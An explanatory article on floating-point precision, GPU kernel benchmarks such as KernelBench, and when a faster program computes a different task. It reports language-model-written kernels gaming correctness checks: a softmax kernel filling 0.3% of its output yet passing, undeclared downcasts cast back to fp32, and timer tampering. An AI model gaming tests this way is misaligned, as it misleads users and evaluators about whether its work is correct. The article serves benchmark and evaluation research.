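# Reduced precision and approximate computation: when a faster program is a real speedup and when it does a different task

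## Background: floating-point numbers, GPU kernels and rewards for speed

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU) and carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) describes a kernel, written by a language model, that the benchmark KernelBench scored at 283 times the speed of PyTorch, the standard machine-learning library. The kernel passed the benchmark's correctness check but filled in only 0.3% of its output.

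Programmers have four main ways to make such a program faster. They can use shorter, less precise numbers, rewrite a formula into an equivalent one that needs fewer steps, skip unneeded work, or replace an exact method with an approximate one. Any of these can give a real speedup, where the user gets an acceptable answer sooner. They can also lead to task substitution, where the program is faster because it computes something the user did not ask for, even if it passes every test.

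### How computers store and round numbers

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a significand, often called the mantissa. Its value is the significand times a power of two, like scientific notation in base 2. The number of exponent bits sets the range of sizes a format covers, and the number of significand bits sets how finely it divides that range. The leading significand bit of a normal number is always 1, so computers do not store it. A format with 10 stored significand bits therefore has 11 in total.

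Most real numbers fall between two representable values, so the hardware has to round them. In a format with p significand bits, rounding a number z to the nearest representable value gives z(1 + ε), where the size of ε is at most u = 2⁻ᵖ, the unit roundoff. The bound is on relative error, so the gaps between neighboring values widen as the numbers grow. Nigel Higham's *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic?* (2020) lists 65,280, 65,536 and 66,048 as consecutive values in the 16-bit format bf16. Storing 65,700 in bf16 therefore gives 65,536, an error of 164, or 0.25%.

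The table below covers the formats that matter most for GPU kernels. The rows for fp32, fp16 and bf16 follow Higham's *Half Precision Arithmetic: fp16 Versus bfloat16* (2018). The two FP8 formats come from *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022), a proposal by engineers from NVIDIA, Arm and Intel.

| Format | Total bits | Sign / exponent / stored mantissa bits | Largest value | Smallest normal value | Unit roundoff |
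|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 32 | 1 / 8 / 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 2⁻²⁴ (0.00000006) |
| TF32 | 19 | 1 / 8 / 10 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 2⁻¹¹ (0.0005) |
| fp16 | 16 | 1 / 5 / 10 | 65,504 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2⁻¹¹ (0.0005) |
| bf16 | 16 | 1 / 8 / 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 2⁻⁸ (0.004) |
| FP8 E4M3 | 8 | 1 / 4 / 3 | 448 | 0.016 | 2⁻⁴ (0.06) |
| FP8 E5M2 | 8 | 1 / 5 / 2 | 57,344 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2⁻³ (0.125) |

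Some tables, including the one in *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores* (Fasi et al., 2021), list machine epsilon instead of unit roundoff. Machine epsilon is the gap between 1 and the next larger number, which is twice the unit roundoff.

TF32 is used only during computation, and data in memory stays in fp32. According to NVIDIA, which introduced TF32 with the A100 GPU, the hardware rounds fp32 inputs to TF32 just before multiplying them, multiplies the rounded values exactly, and adds up the products in fp32.

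The two 16-bit formats, bf16 and fp16, divide their bits differently between range and precision. Bf16 has the same exponent range as fp32, so conversion from fp32 rarely overflows, but it has only about three decimal digits of precision. Fp16 has about four, but its largest finite value is 65,504. The FP8 formats have such a narrow range that software usually multiplies a whole tensor (an array of numbers) by a scaling factor before converting it, so that its largest entry is near the top of the range. Any entry that still overflows becomes the largest representable value.

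Most kernels use more than one format. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) describes the usual pattern for normalization kernels, which rescale rows of numbers. These kernels load bf16 inputs, convert them to fp32 for the sums and store the result in bf16. A precision plan specifies the format to which a program must round each intermediate and final value.

### Why two correct kernels disagree

Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Between 256 and 512, bf16 can represent only even numbers. Suppose a program computes 256 + 1 + 1 from left to right, rounding to bf16 after each step. The first sum, 257, lies halfway between 256 and 258, and ties round by default to the value whose last bit is 0, which is 256. The second addition also rounds to 256, so that is the final result. If the program adds the two ones first, it gets 2 and then 258, which is exact.

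Wider formats have the same problem at more extreme values. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows that (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The post also describes adding 1, 0.01, 0.00001, 10⁻¹⁰ and their negatives in 10,000 random orders. The true total is zero, but the experiment produced 102 different totals, the largest about 8 × 10⁻¹⁷.

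A parallel program has to choose an order in which to add numbers. To add 100 numbers, a kernel may split them into five groups of 20, sum each group on a separate core and then combine the five partial sums. Another kernel will split the work differently, and the same kernel may do so when it processes a larger batch. Thinking Machines multiplied one row by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, and the two results differed by as much as 1,669 in a single element. Each element was a sum of 4,096 products of up to a million each, so the difference is less alarming than it looks. Running the same matrix multiplication again on the same data and the same machine usually gives identical bits, so the difference is not random noise.

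Results also vary with the hardware, because IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, does not prescribe an order for the additions in a dot product. Fasi et al. quote NVIDIA documentation that leaves the order "unspecified" for the company's matrix units.

*MKEvolve*, a 2026 paper on generating kernels with several AI agents, reports the largest absolute differences between correct GPU kernels and an fp32 reference on a CPU. In fp32, they ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁹ for softmax, which turns a row of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1, to about 0.001 for a two-dimensional convolution. In bf16, they ranged from about 0.00003 for softmax to about 0.5 for matrix multiplication. A test that required identical bits would routinely reject correct kernels.

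### Kernels and matrix units

One of the simplest kernels adds two lists of numbers. The GPU starts many threads at once, and each thread works out its position in the lists, reads the two numbers there and writes their sum. Most researchers write a line of PyTorch such as `a + b` instead of writing a kernel, and PyTorch calls one that specialists have already tuned.

Matrix multiplication takes up most of the running time of large language models. Agarwal and colleagues profiled text generation in two language models and found that highly tuned matrix and attention kernels took 80% and 86% of the running time. Since 2017, NVIDIA has built dedicated matrix units, called tensor cores, into its data-center GPUs. Each tensor core multiplies two small blocks of numbers and adds the product to a third.

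A GPU's matrix units gain the most from low precision. The size of a multiplier circuit grows roughly with the square of the significand's length, so a chip can fit many more short multipliers than long ones. On the A100, a matrix unit multiplies an 8 × 8 block by an 8 × 4 block in fp16 or bf16, but only a 4 × 8 block by an 8 × 4 block in TF32. According to NVIDIA, TF32 on the matrix units has 8 times the throughput of fp32 on the GPU's ordinary cores, and the 16-bit formats have 16 times. A 16-bit number also takes half as long as an fp32 number to move to and from memory.

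How much this helps depends on whether arithmetic or memory speed limits the operation. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, estimates both limits for multiplying two 4096 × 4096 bf16 matrices on an H100, a later NVIDIA GPU. The multiplication needs about 137 billion arithmetic operations and moves about 96 MB of data. At the chip's peak rates, the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds and the data transfer at least 0.029, so arithmetic sets the limit. Softmax does little arithmetic per number, so memory speed limits it instead. Agarwal and colleagues investigated the 283× softmax kernel only because no kernel could read and write that much data so fast.

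### The usual test and the usual reward

A typical test needs a reference and a baseline. The reference is the trusted implementation, usually in PyTorch, whose output the tester compares with the candidate's. The baseline is the implementation whose running time defines the speedup. Often one PyTorch program serves as both, but the two can differ. For example, Agarwal and colleagues timed their candidates against the fastest of several ways of running the PyTorch code.

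The tester generates random inputs of a fixed shape, runs the reference and the candidate on them, and compares the outputs element by element. The candidate passes if every element satisfies

|candidate − reference| ≤ atol + rtol × |reference|

where atol is the absolute tolerance and rtol the relative one. The relative term lets the allowance grow with the size of the value. The absolute term covers values at or near zero, where a purely relative allowance would shrink to nothing. For bf16, the defaults in PyTorch's own testing function are rtol = 0.016 and atol = 0.00001, as Shi reports. Where the reference output is 2, a candidate may then be off by about 0.032, and where it is 0, by only 0.00001. The default rtol for fp32 is 0.0000013, roughly 12,000 times stricter.

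The tester then times both programs and divides the baseline's time by the candidate's. A speed reward turns this into a training signal for a language model:

reward = speedup if the candidate passes, and 0 if it does not

Real versions add details such as a cap. In *Toward Better HIP Kernel Generation for AMD GPUs*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, a model earned a positive reward when its kernel compiled and passed the correctness check, and the reward grew with the measured speedup over PyTorch, up to a limit of 3×. Under this kind of rule, a kernel that barely passes earns as much as an equally fast one with no error. The model can therefore earn more by making a kernel faster, up to the cap, but not by making it more accurate than the tolerance requires.

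### KernelBench

Much of the evidence on these rewards comes from KernelBench, which researchers at Stanford and Princeton released in 2025. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, collected 250 PyTorch tasks at three levels:

- Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication, a convolution or a softmax.
- Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, which a good programmer might fuse into one kernel.
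- Level 3 has 50 complete neural networks, such as the image classifier AlexNet.

For each task, the language model receives a PyTorch class named `Model` and code that fixes the shape and format of the inputs. It must return a class named `ModelNew` that does the same job faster, and it may use any programming language. The standard prompt gives it "complete freedom" in choosing which operations to replace and invites algorithmic changes, but does not state how accurate the result must be.

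The benchmark compares the two classes on five random inputs. At launch it set both tolerances to 0.01, which Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, in its launch post *KernelBench*, called generous, so as to allow changes of precision and algorithm; the correct outputs in the 283× softmax case were around 0.0000025, so far below the allowance that a kernel could pass with almost nothing written. For speed, the benchmark runs each class three times to warm up and then 100 times on the clock, and takes the mean. The headline score, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which the kernel is correct and its speedup exceeds a threshold p:

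fast_p = (1/N) × (number of tasks that are correct and have speedup > p)

Here N is the number of tasks. So fast₀ measures correctness alone, and fast₁ counts the kernels that are both correct and faster than PyTorch. According to *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026), every published benchmark in this family checks correctness by comparing outputs at a fixed shape, on a small number of samples, within a tolerance.

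Models have improved quickly on these tasks. In early 2025 the best models beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the tasks on average. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote correct kernels for 91.1% of the 56 level 1 problems on which Agarwal and colleagues scored it. After independent verification, 22 of its kernels were faster than PyTorch, with a median speedup of 1.235×.

People who train AI research agents like tasks of this kind for practical reasons. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), from an organization that evaluates AI systems, calls fast kernels a concrete bottleneck in AI development, so an agent that writes them well saves money and time. The scoring also looks easy. Nobody has to write model answers, because the PyTorch code already defines the right output, and a machine can grade thousands of attempts. The launch post described GPU programming as a task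 with "strong verification mechanisms and clear feedback signals" and recommended it for reinforcement learning. Others took up the idea within months. *Kevin* (2025) describes a model whose share of correct kernels rose from 56% to 82% after reinforcement learning on 180 KernelBench tasks.

Checking that a faster program still gives correct results is harder than timing it. Ouyang and colleagues note that no procedure can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent, so they test kernels on random inputs. To justify using only five, they ran a trial on 100 generated kernels. The 50 kernels that passed on all five inputs also passed on all 100 inputs, and the 19 that ran but produced wrong values failed on every input. This is good evidence that more inputs of the same kind would have changed little, but it gives no evidence about the tolerance, because the trial varied only the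 number of inputs.

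## What it means for a faster program to do the same task

Two correct kernels can return different numbers, so calling one a faster version of the other requires a definition of "the same task". Programmers use four definitions, from strictest to loosest: identical bits, the same mathematical function under a stated precision plan, an output within an error bound, and equal quality on a downstream measure, such as the accuracy of the model that uses the kernel.

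### Four standards of sameness

Requiring identical bits is the simplest standard to check, because nobody has to decide how much error is acceptable. *AllotNet* (2026), which presents a model of moral judgment in humanitarian aid, reports that the fp32 version of one component matched a version in the Python numerical library numpy bit for bit on 100,000 rows of data. The order in which a kernel adds numbers affects the last few bits of its result, so this standard rules out a lot of ordinary tuning.

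A precision plan fixes the formula and the roundings but not the order of the additions. A kernel may add up a row in any order, but it violates the plan if it keeps the running total in bf16 where the plan specifies fp32.

When a task is defined by an error bound, a program can use any formula, number format or algorithm whose result is close enough to the right answer. The most common version checks the result against absolute and relative tolerances (atol and rtol).

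With a downstream measure, the tester checks a result that depends on the kernel's output, such as how well a language model predicts text or whether a game looks right on the screen, rather than the output itself. MLPerf, an industry benchmark suite for AI hardware, does this when it measures how long it takes to train a model to a set quality target.

The standards are ordered from strict to loose by how much freedom they give the programmer, but a program that meets one standard can still fail a looser one. In Shi's example, a kernel multiplies 4,096 ones by 1 + 3 × 2⁻⁹ and adds up the products. Storing the multiplier in bf16 rounds it to 1 + 4 × 2⁻⁹, so every product has the same error and the total is 4,128 instead of 4,120. This kernel is correct under a plan that puts the multiplier in bf16, but it fails an error bound of 5.

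### Precision plans and legal outputs

Shi formalizes the precision-plan standard, starting with a reference program R, a fixed sequence of tensor operations in exact real arithmetic. Its result on an input x is v = R(x). In practice, Shi's software approximates R in float64, the 64-bit floating-point format.

The precision plan, written Π, lists the decisions that every implementation must respect:

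- the format of each stored intermediate value and each output
- the format in which each sum accumulates
- the format of each quantizer (a step that squeezes numbers into a very small format), and how many numbers share one scaling factor
- the accuracy that each library function, such as the exponential, must reach

The plan does not fix the order of the additions, the way a kernel cuts the work into tiles, or whether the hardware fuses a multiplication and an addition into one step with a single rounding. The class 𝒦(R, Π) contains every implementation that computes R with the roundings in Π, in any permitted order. The legal outputs on x are whatever those implementations return:

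L(x) = {K(x) : K ∈ 𝒦(R, Π)}

For the sum 256 + 1 + 1 with a bf16 output, the plan determines which answers are correct. If the plan is to accumulate in bf16, the result depends on the order of addition, so L(x) = {256, 258} and both are legal. If the plan is to accumulate in fp32 and round to bf16 once at the end, every order gives 258, so 258 is the only legal output.

Suppose that, under the fp32 plan, a programmer splits the sum between two threads and each thread saves its partial sum in bf16. One thread computes 256 + 1 = 257 and saves 256. The final addition gives 257 again, and the kernel stores 256, which is not a legal output. Shi's example is split-K, which cuts a long matrix product into pieces that run in parallel. If the pieces store their partial sums in low precision, the kernel performs roundings that are not in the plan, so it falls outside the class.

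Reordering a sum is allowed, but adding a rounding that isn't in the plan is not. A sum of n numbers takes n − 1 additions in any order, so a reordered kernel performs the same number of fp32 roundings, all of which the plan includes. The plan does not include a bf16 rounding in the middle, and the error from that rounding can be 65,536 times as large as the error from an fp32 one. A programmer who wants the split version can add the extra rounding to the plan, which makes the same code correct. Some libraries offer this choice. Liger-Kernel, an open-source collection of kernels for training language models, has a normalization kernel that can apply its weights in either bf16 or fp32.

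Whether a program belongs to the class depends on how it computes, which a single output may not show. If the two threads had split the numbers as 256 and 1 + 1, they would have saved both partial sums exactly and returned 258. The kernel would still have a rounding step where it should not, but a test that accepts every legal output could not detect it with that split.

### Accuracy and parity

There are two natural choices for the reference program R. In what Shi calls accuracy mode, R is the intended mathematics, and every rounding counts as error. In parity mode, R also includes selected rounding steps from a trusted implementation. Parity mode still allows additions in any order, so it does not require bit-identical results.

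The choice can reverse a verdict. Shi looked at one element of a gradient (the derivatives that training uses to adjust a model) from RMSNorm, an operation that divides each row of numbers by its root mean square:

| Program | Value | Distance from float64 |
|---|---|---|
| float64 reference | 0.00146491 | |
| Liger kernel, bf16 | 0.00146484 | 0.005% |
| PyTorch, bf16 | 0.0018158 | 24% |

In accuracy mode, the Liger kernel's value is the closest bf16 number to the float64 result, while PyTorch's value is 46 bf16 steps away. But if a tester treats the bf16 PyTorch program as the definition of the task, the more accurate Liger kernel fails, because the two programs differ by 0.00035 and PyTorch's default test allows a difference of about 0.00004 here.

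Parity is still a sensible goal, because a team that has to reproduce a published model's behavior may care more about agreement with the original code than about the exact formula. In December 2025 the developers of Liger-Kernel changed their kernel for GEGLU, a layer that multiplies one half of its input by a function of the other half. They added a rounding to bf16 partway through to match the version from the AI company Hugging Face, which rounds there. The old kernel was more accurate than Hugging Face's, and both the old and new kernels pass Shi's accuracy check. A faster GEGLU kernel without the rounding would therefore be a real speedup for a user who wants an accurate result, but it would do a different task for a user who needs to match Hugging Face's output.

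### The LINPACK rules

Supercomputer rankings have long had written rules about what counts as doing the same task. Since 1993, TOP500 has ranked the world's 500 fastest computers by their speed on LINPACK, a benchmark that solves a large system of linear equations, Ax = b. The score is the number of floating-point operations divided by the time taken.

Netlib's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Linpack Benchmark and Top500* describes three versions of the benchmark, with different amounts of freedom:

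- For 100 equations, entrants must run the given Fortran code without changing even a comment. Only the compiler may optimize it.
- For 1,000 equations, they may use any method and any programming language, as long as the solution is accurate enough.
- For the version behind the TOP500 list, they may also choose the size of the problem and replace the solver code.

All three require 64-bit arithmetic and an accuracy test. The program substitutes its solution x into the equations Ax = b and measures the difference between the two sides, relative to the size of the problem and the 64-bit rounding error. The result should be around 1, and a value far above 100 suggests a wrong answer. Unlike a fixed tolerance, this error bound adapts to the problem.

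TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* requires a particular method as well as an accurate answer. Entrants must use LU factorization with partial pivoting, the textbook elimination method with row swaps for stability, and perform 2/3 n³ + O(n²) operations in 64-bit arithmetic. TOP500 says this excludes fast matrix multiplication, solving in lower precision and then refining the answer, and emulating floating-point arithmetic with integers. HPL-AI, a separate contest for lower precision, accepts 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic in the factorization but still checks the answer in 64 bits.

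Strassen's method is the best-known fast way to multiply matrices. Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices the usual way takes 8 multiplications, while Strassen's method takes 7 but needs more additions. It can also be applied to the blocks of a large matrix, then to the blocks within those blocks. Three rounds leave (7/8)³, or about 67%, of the multiplications. Netlib notes in passing that the numerical error can be 10 to 100 times larger, but bans the method because it would "distort the true execution rate". The score assumes the standard number of operations, so a program that skipped a third of the multiplications would be credited with operations it didn't perform.

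For an engineer who only needs x, Strassen's method is a real speedup, provided the result still passes the accuracy test. Using it for TOP500 would substitute a different task, because the benchmark is meant to measure how fast a machine does a known amount of arithmetic.

Two related benchmarks have further requirements. HPC Challenge, a set of seven supercomputer tests, lets entrants replace one algorithm with another, although Strassen's method is still banned in the LINPACK part. Entrants must disclose the change, a committee reviews it, and the new algorithm must be as robust as the old one. Passing the verification test is only "a necessary condition" for approval. HPCG, a benchmark based on a different kind of equation solver, requires 64-bit inputs, intermediate values and outputs. It also bans compressing the data. The test matrix has a predictable structure that compresses unusually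 well, and most real solvers could not achieve the same saving.

### The 3DMark03 dispute

A similar argument arose over graphics cards in 2003. Futuremark's benchmark 3DMark03 drew game-like scenes and scored how well a card handled them. The scenes used shaders, small programs that a graphics card runs to compute the positions and colors of what it draws. The benchmark's instructions reached the card through the driver, software from the card's manufacturer that translates a program's instructions for the hardware.

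Futuremark's *Audit Report* (2003) identified eight places where NVIDIA's drivers recognized parts of 3DMark03 and changed the work. In one scene, the driver left out the sky just beyond the edge of the default camera's view. In others, it skipped clearing the memory that holds the next frame. The driver also replaced the benchmark's water shader with its own, which more than doubled the early frame rate on some systems and drew a similar but not identical picture.

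To show that drivers were detecting 3DMark03, Futuremark made trivial edits to the benchmark, such as swapping two registers in a shader, that changed neither the picture nor the amount of work. The drivers no longer recognized it, and the score of a GeForce FX 5900 Ultra fell from 5,806 to 4,679, a drop of 19.4%. Futuremark reported the drop as 24.1%, which is how much detection had raised the score.

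Even the strictest standard, identical bits, can miss the missing sky. As long as the camera stays on its default path, cutting off the sky just outside the view need not change any pixels. Testers found the trick because the developers' version of 3DMark03 let them move the camera freely, and when they turned it, the sky stopped abruptly. A standard of sameness therefore has to say which inputs it covers, because a program can produce identical bits on the tested inputs and be plainly wrong on others.

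Futuremark called the changes cheats partly because they lowered image quality, a choice it said only the user and the game's developer should make. The changes also reduced the work on one company's card, although the benchmark instructs every card to do the same amount. Futuremark's example was a shader run at lower precision "against the program's instructions". In its view, legitimate optimization makes the driver more efficient and leaves the image exactly as the developer intended.

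ATI, NVIDIA's main rival, had a better defense. Its score fell by 1.9% on the edited benchmark, and it admitted that its drivers replaced two shaders. According to The Register's *ATI admits it 'optimised' drivers for 3DMark 03*, the company said the replacements were "mathematically and functionally identical", ran in full precision and only reordered instructions. If so, they would probably meet a precision-plan standard. ATI promised to remove the replacements anyway, because they cast doubt on the benchmark results.

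Less than two weeks after the audit, Futuremark reversed its position and, in a joint statement with NVIDIA, called NVIDIA's driver design "an application specific optimisation and not a cheat". As The Register's *FutureMark* (2003) explains, part of the argument was that the cards had no common precision. ATI's best chip worked in 24-bit floating point, while NVIDIA's could switch between 32-bit and 16-bit floating point and 12-bit integers. A shader tuned for one chip would not suit the other. The Register also suspected that Futuremark could not risk antagonizing NVIDIA, so the reversal is weak evidence about what counts as an optimization.

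In a statement copied into Pratt's forum thread *NVida cheats on Benchmarks!*, John Carmack, the programmer behind the game *Doom*, called it "indefensible" to secretly rewrite a program's shader if the output could change outside controlled conditions. He considered it generally acceptable to rewrite the shader to do exactly the same thing more efficiently, or to lower its precision if the driver could work out from the data that 16 or even 12 bits would lose nothing in the picture on the screen. On this view, justifying a downcast takes an argument that covers every input the program might receive, not just a good picture in one test.

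In September 2003 Futuremark (2003) set four rules. Drivers could not change the rendering quality that 3DMark requested, detect 3DMark, or use data gathered from running it. General optimizations were acceptable only if the result was "mathematically consistent" with Microsoft's reference renderer. These rules ban ATI's shaders too, even if they were exact, because the driver had to recognize 3DMark to use them. Futuremark conceded that replacing a program's instructions might be acceptable for a game. But people use 3DMark scores to predict how a card will run other software, so an optimization that works only in 3DMark makes the score misleading even if the image is perfect.

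### Is a downcast a speedup?

People who write and test GPU kernels now disagree about downcasting in much the same way. Those who count it as a speedup point out that engineers train and run large models in 16-bit formats every day, and that chipmakers design hardware for these formats. KernelBench deliberately allowed such changes. A user who would have chosen fp16 anyway loses nothing when a kernel uses it.

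Even on this view, the source of a speedup can be unclear. *KernelOPT* (2026), a paper on a system that searches for faster kernels, reports a matrix multiplication kernel that converts its inputs to fp16 and runs 2.89 times as fast as its baseline. The paper notes that only a baseline at the same precision could show how much of the gain came from the conversion and how much from better use of the GPU. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) made a similar comparison by allowing the PyTorch baseline to use TF32. On KernelBench's level 2 tasks, the speedup of kernels from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 1.67× to 0.88×, so most of the apparent gain was available by enabling TF32 in PyTorch.

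Several groups, by contrast, treat an undeclared downcast as a substitution. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), which measures kernels against the limits of the hardware, classes it as an exploit. Agents computed in a format such as fp16, then converted the result back to fp32 to pass validation. This was the most common exploit in the benchmark, ahead of timer tampering, and appeared in 259 kernels, or 6.4% of all submissions. *CuTeGen* (2026) found lower-precision kernels in 24% of the cases where CudaForge, a rival kernel generator, reported a speedup. According to the paper, such changes can "silently reduce numerical reliability" once a kernel becomes part of a larger system.

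How much a downcast matters depends on how the output is used. In *AllotNet*, switching the same component to TF32 left only 51.4% of the rows within a tolerance of 0.001, and the paper rules out TF32 for that component. The failure is unsurprising, because for values near 1 that tolerance is only about twice the unit roundoff of TF32. Errors of that size might not matter in another application.

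Turing's *Introducing KernelQuest* (2026) describes a benchmark that takes the strict side but still allows low precision in some tasks. Its 28 tasks on large transformer and mixture-of-experts models use fp16, to match how people deploy such models. The other 72 use fp32, and their rules forbid TF32 and conversion to smaller formats. In one fp32 task, built around an attention operation, the target was a speedup of 1.63×. Eleven of the twelve attempts beat it, but only one was valid, a true fp32 kernel that reached 1.70× and was the slowest of the eleven. Of the other ten, seven ran their dot products on the tensor cores and one emulated fp32 on half-precision hardware.

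When a task's precision is specified, there is much less room to argue about whether a faster program does the same task. An fp16 kernel for an fp16 task is a speedup, while a TF32 kernel for a task that requires fp32 does a different task, even if many engineers would have accepted TF32. The hard cases are tasks with no specified precision. KernelBench's inputs are in fp32, which is also PyTorch's default, so a reader can take fp32 as a requirement or as a result of the default.

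*Kernel Contracts* (2026) proposes to remove the ambiguity with a written contract for each kernel, which would include the tolerance, the reference and the method of measurement. Whoever writes a contract must show that it can be tested by pointing to a program that violates it but still passes basic functional tests. In one of the paper's case studies, Huawei's Ascend chips silently changed the precision of a computation. The substitution happened below the kernel, as it did with NVIDIA's drivers in 2003.

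Suppose a kernel accumulates in bf16 and passes a test with a tolerance of 0.01. If the precision plan allows bf16 accumulation, the kernel is correct, even if a stricter test would wrongly reject it. If the plan calls for fp32, the kernel passes only because the tolerance is wide. For any program that gains speed by computing less, the question is whether the specification allows the reduction or only the test does.

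## Lower-precision arithmetic

Lower-precision numbers make a kernel faster because the GPU moves fewer bytes and can use its matrix units. Stanford's Hazy Research group (2024) puts the H100's speed at 989 trillion operations per second for multiplying half-precision matrices and about 60 trillion for everything else.

Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab estimated the time needed to multiply two 4096 × 4096 bf16 matrices, and these rates let us extend the estimate to other formats. The table gives the shortest possible times, assuming that TF32 runs at half the rate of bf16.

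| Arithmetic | Time to compute | Time to move the data |
|---|---|---|
| fp32 on the ordinary cores | 2.3 ms | 0.06 ms |
| TF32 on the matrix units | 0.28 ms | 0.06 ms |
| bf16 on the matrix units | 0.14 ms | 0.03 ms |

Arithmetic limits the speed in every row, so the whole gain comes from the matrix units. Adding two matrices of the same size takes so little arithmetic that memory limits the speed instead, so bf16 can at most double it. Large gains from low precision therefore come from operations that contain a matrix multiplication or a convolution.

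### Rounding once and rounding a million times

Converting a number to a smaller format costs one rounding, with a relative error of at most the unit roundoff u. A running total costs a rounding at every addition, and these errors can build up. For a sum of n products, Shi gives the classical worst-case bound

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ γₙ × (sum of the sizes of the products), where γₙ = nu / (1 − nu)

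The bound holds only if nu is less than 1. For small nu, γₙ is close to nu, which is the error if every rounding error is as large as possible and has the same sign.

In practice, rounding goes up about as often as down, so most of the errors cancel, much as a random walk of n steps usually ends about √n steps from its start. In 2019 Higham and Mary derived a bound from this by treating rounding errors as independent random variables with mean zero. Their bound replaces the factor γₙ with a smaller one, about λ√n·u, and holds with probability at least 1 − 2n·exp(−λ²(1 − u)²/2), where λ sets the confidence level. For a million terms, λ = 6.2 gives 99% confidence.

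The table compares the two growth rates for n = 10⁶:

| Format of the running total | u | Worst case, nu | Typical, √n·u |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 0.00000006 | 0.06 | 0.00006 |
| fp16 | 0.0005 | 488 | 0.49 |
| bf16 | 0.004 | 3,906 | 3.9 |

In fp32, the worst-case relative error is about 6%, and the 99% bound is about 0.04%. In bf16, both figures are above 100%, so neither bound guarantees anything. If all the terms are positive, even a program that returned 0 would have a relative error of exactly 100%.

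A simple sum shows that the bf16 figures are not exaggerated. If a kernel adds a million ones from left to right in bf16, the total stops growing at 256, because 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. In fp16 the total stops at 2,048. In fp32 the sum is exact, because the total would not stop growing until 16,777,216. The probabilistic bound also fails on this example. Shi warns that its zero-average assumption does not hold for structured inputs, such as tensors of identical values, because the same rounding error repeats.

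The error also depends on the order of addition. If a kernel adds the numbers in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, each of a million numbers passes through only about 20 additions, so the worst-case error in bf16 falls to about 8%. Parallel kernels usually do something in between, where each thread adds up a stretch of numbers and the kernel then combines the partial sums.

### Low-precision storage, fp32 totals

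Most kernels get the speed of small formats without these errors by storing data in a small format and adding in fp32. Each stored number is then rounded only once, so each term in a sum of bf16 products is off by at most about 2u, or 0.8%. If the products are all positive, the same bound holds for the whole sum, however many terms it has. For 4,096 terms, the fp32 additions contribute at most another 0.02%, and storing the result in bf16 adds up to 0.4%. With a running total in bf16, nu would be 16, and the worst-case bound would give no guarantee.

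NVIDIA's matrix units can multiply 16-bit numbers and add the products in fp32, so the safer fp32 total need not slow a program much. According to Shi, programs usually use fp32 for running totals and row statistics such as the mean, fp16 or bf16 for a network's weights and intermediate values, and FP8 for the inputs to some matrix multiplications.

4-bit formats use the same pattern with an extra layer of scaling. NVFP4, which NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs support, stores each number as a sign and one of eight magnitudes (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6). Each block of 16 numbers shares a scaling factor in FP8 E4M3, and the whole tensor has another in fp32. If the product of the two factors is 0.125 for a block, the largest magnitude the block can hold is 0.75, and the next largest is 0.5.

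*MKEvolve* treats keeping a running total in the wrong format as a bug. Its developers tested correctness checks by planting faults that people commonly introduce when they write kernels, and two of these switched the running totals in a language model's matrix multiplication from fp32 to bf16. The developers also found that errors in correct bf16 kernels were about 1,000 times as large as in fp32 ones. The unit roundoffs differ by a factor of 65,536, but a correct bf16 kernel makes its main error once, when it stores the result, while the fp32 error grows with the number of terms. For a sum of 4,096 terms, the typical fp32 error is 64 times the fp32 unit roundoff, which would reduce the ratio to 1,024.

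### Choosing a tolerance chooses a format

Each number format has a smallest error that it can guarantee, so choosing a benchmark's error tolerance also determines which formats can pass, whether or not anyone intended this.

Suppose that the correct output is just above 1 and the test sets atol and rtol to the same value τ, as KernelBench does. The allowance is then about 2τ. The table shows whether a kernel with no error except the rounding of its output can pass:

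| Format that rounds the output | Largest error just above 1 | τ = 10⁻² | τ = 10⁻³ | τ = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 0.00000006 | pass | pass | pass |
| fp16 or TF32 | 0.0005 | pass | pass | fail |
| bf16 | 0.004 | pass | fail | fail |
| FP8 E4M3 | 0.06 | fail | fail | fail |
| FP8 E5M2 | 0.125 | fail | fail | fail |

When a kernel stores values in bf16, about half of those just above 1 have rounding errors larger than the test allows at τ = 10⁻³, and one such error is enough to fail the test.

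KernelBench's original tolerance of 10⁻² let a kernel return bf16 results for an fp32 task. The version that Agarwal and colleagues used lowers the tolerance to 10⁻⁴ for fp32 tasks but keeps 10⁻² for fp16 and bf16 tasks. The lower tolerance rules out bf16 results for fp32 outputs near 1, but a kernel can still do an fp16 task in bf16, which is eight times coarser. PyTorch's default relative tolerances follow each format's precision more closely, at about 4 times the unit roundoff for bf16, 2 times for fp16 (a tolerance of 0.001) and 22 times for fp32.

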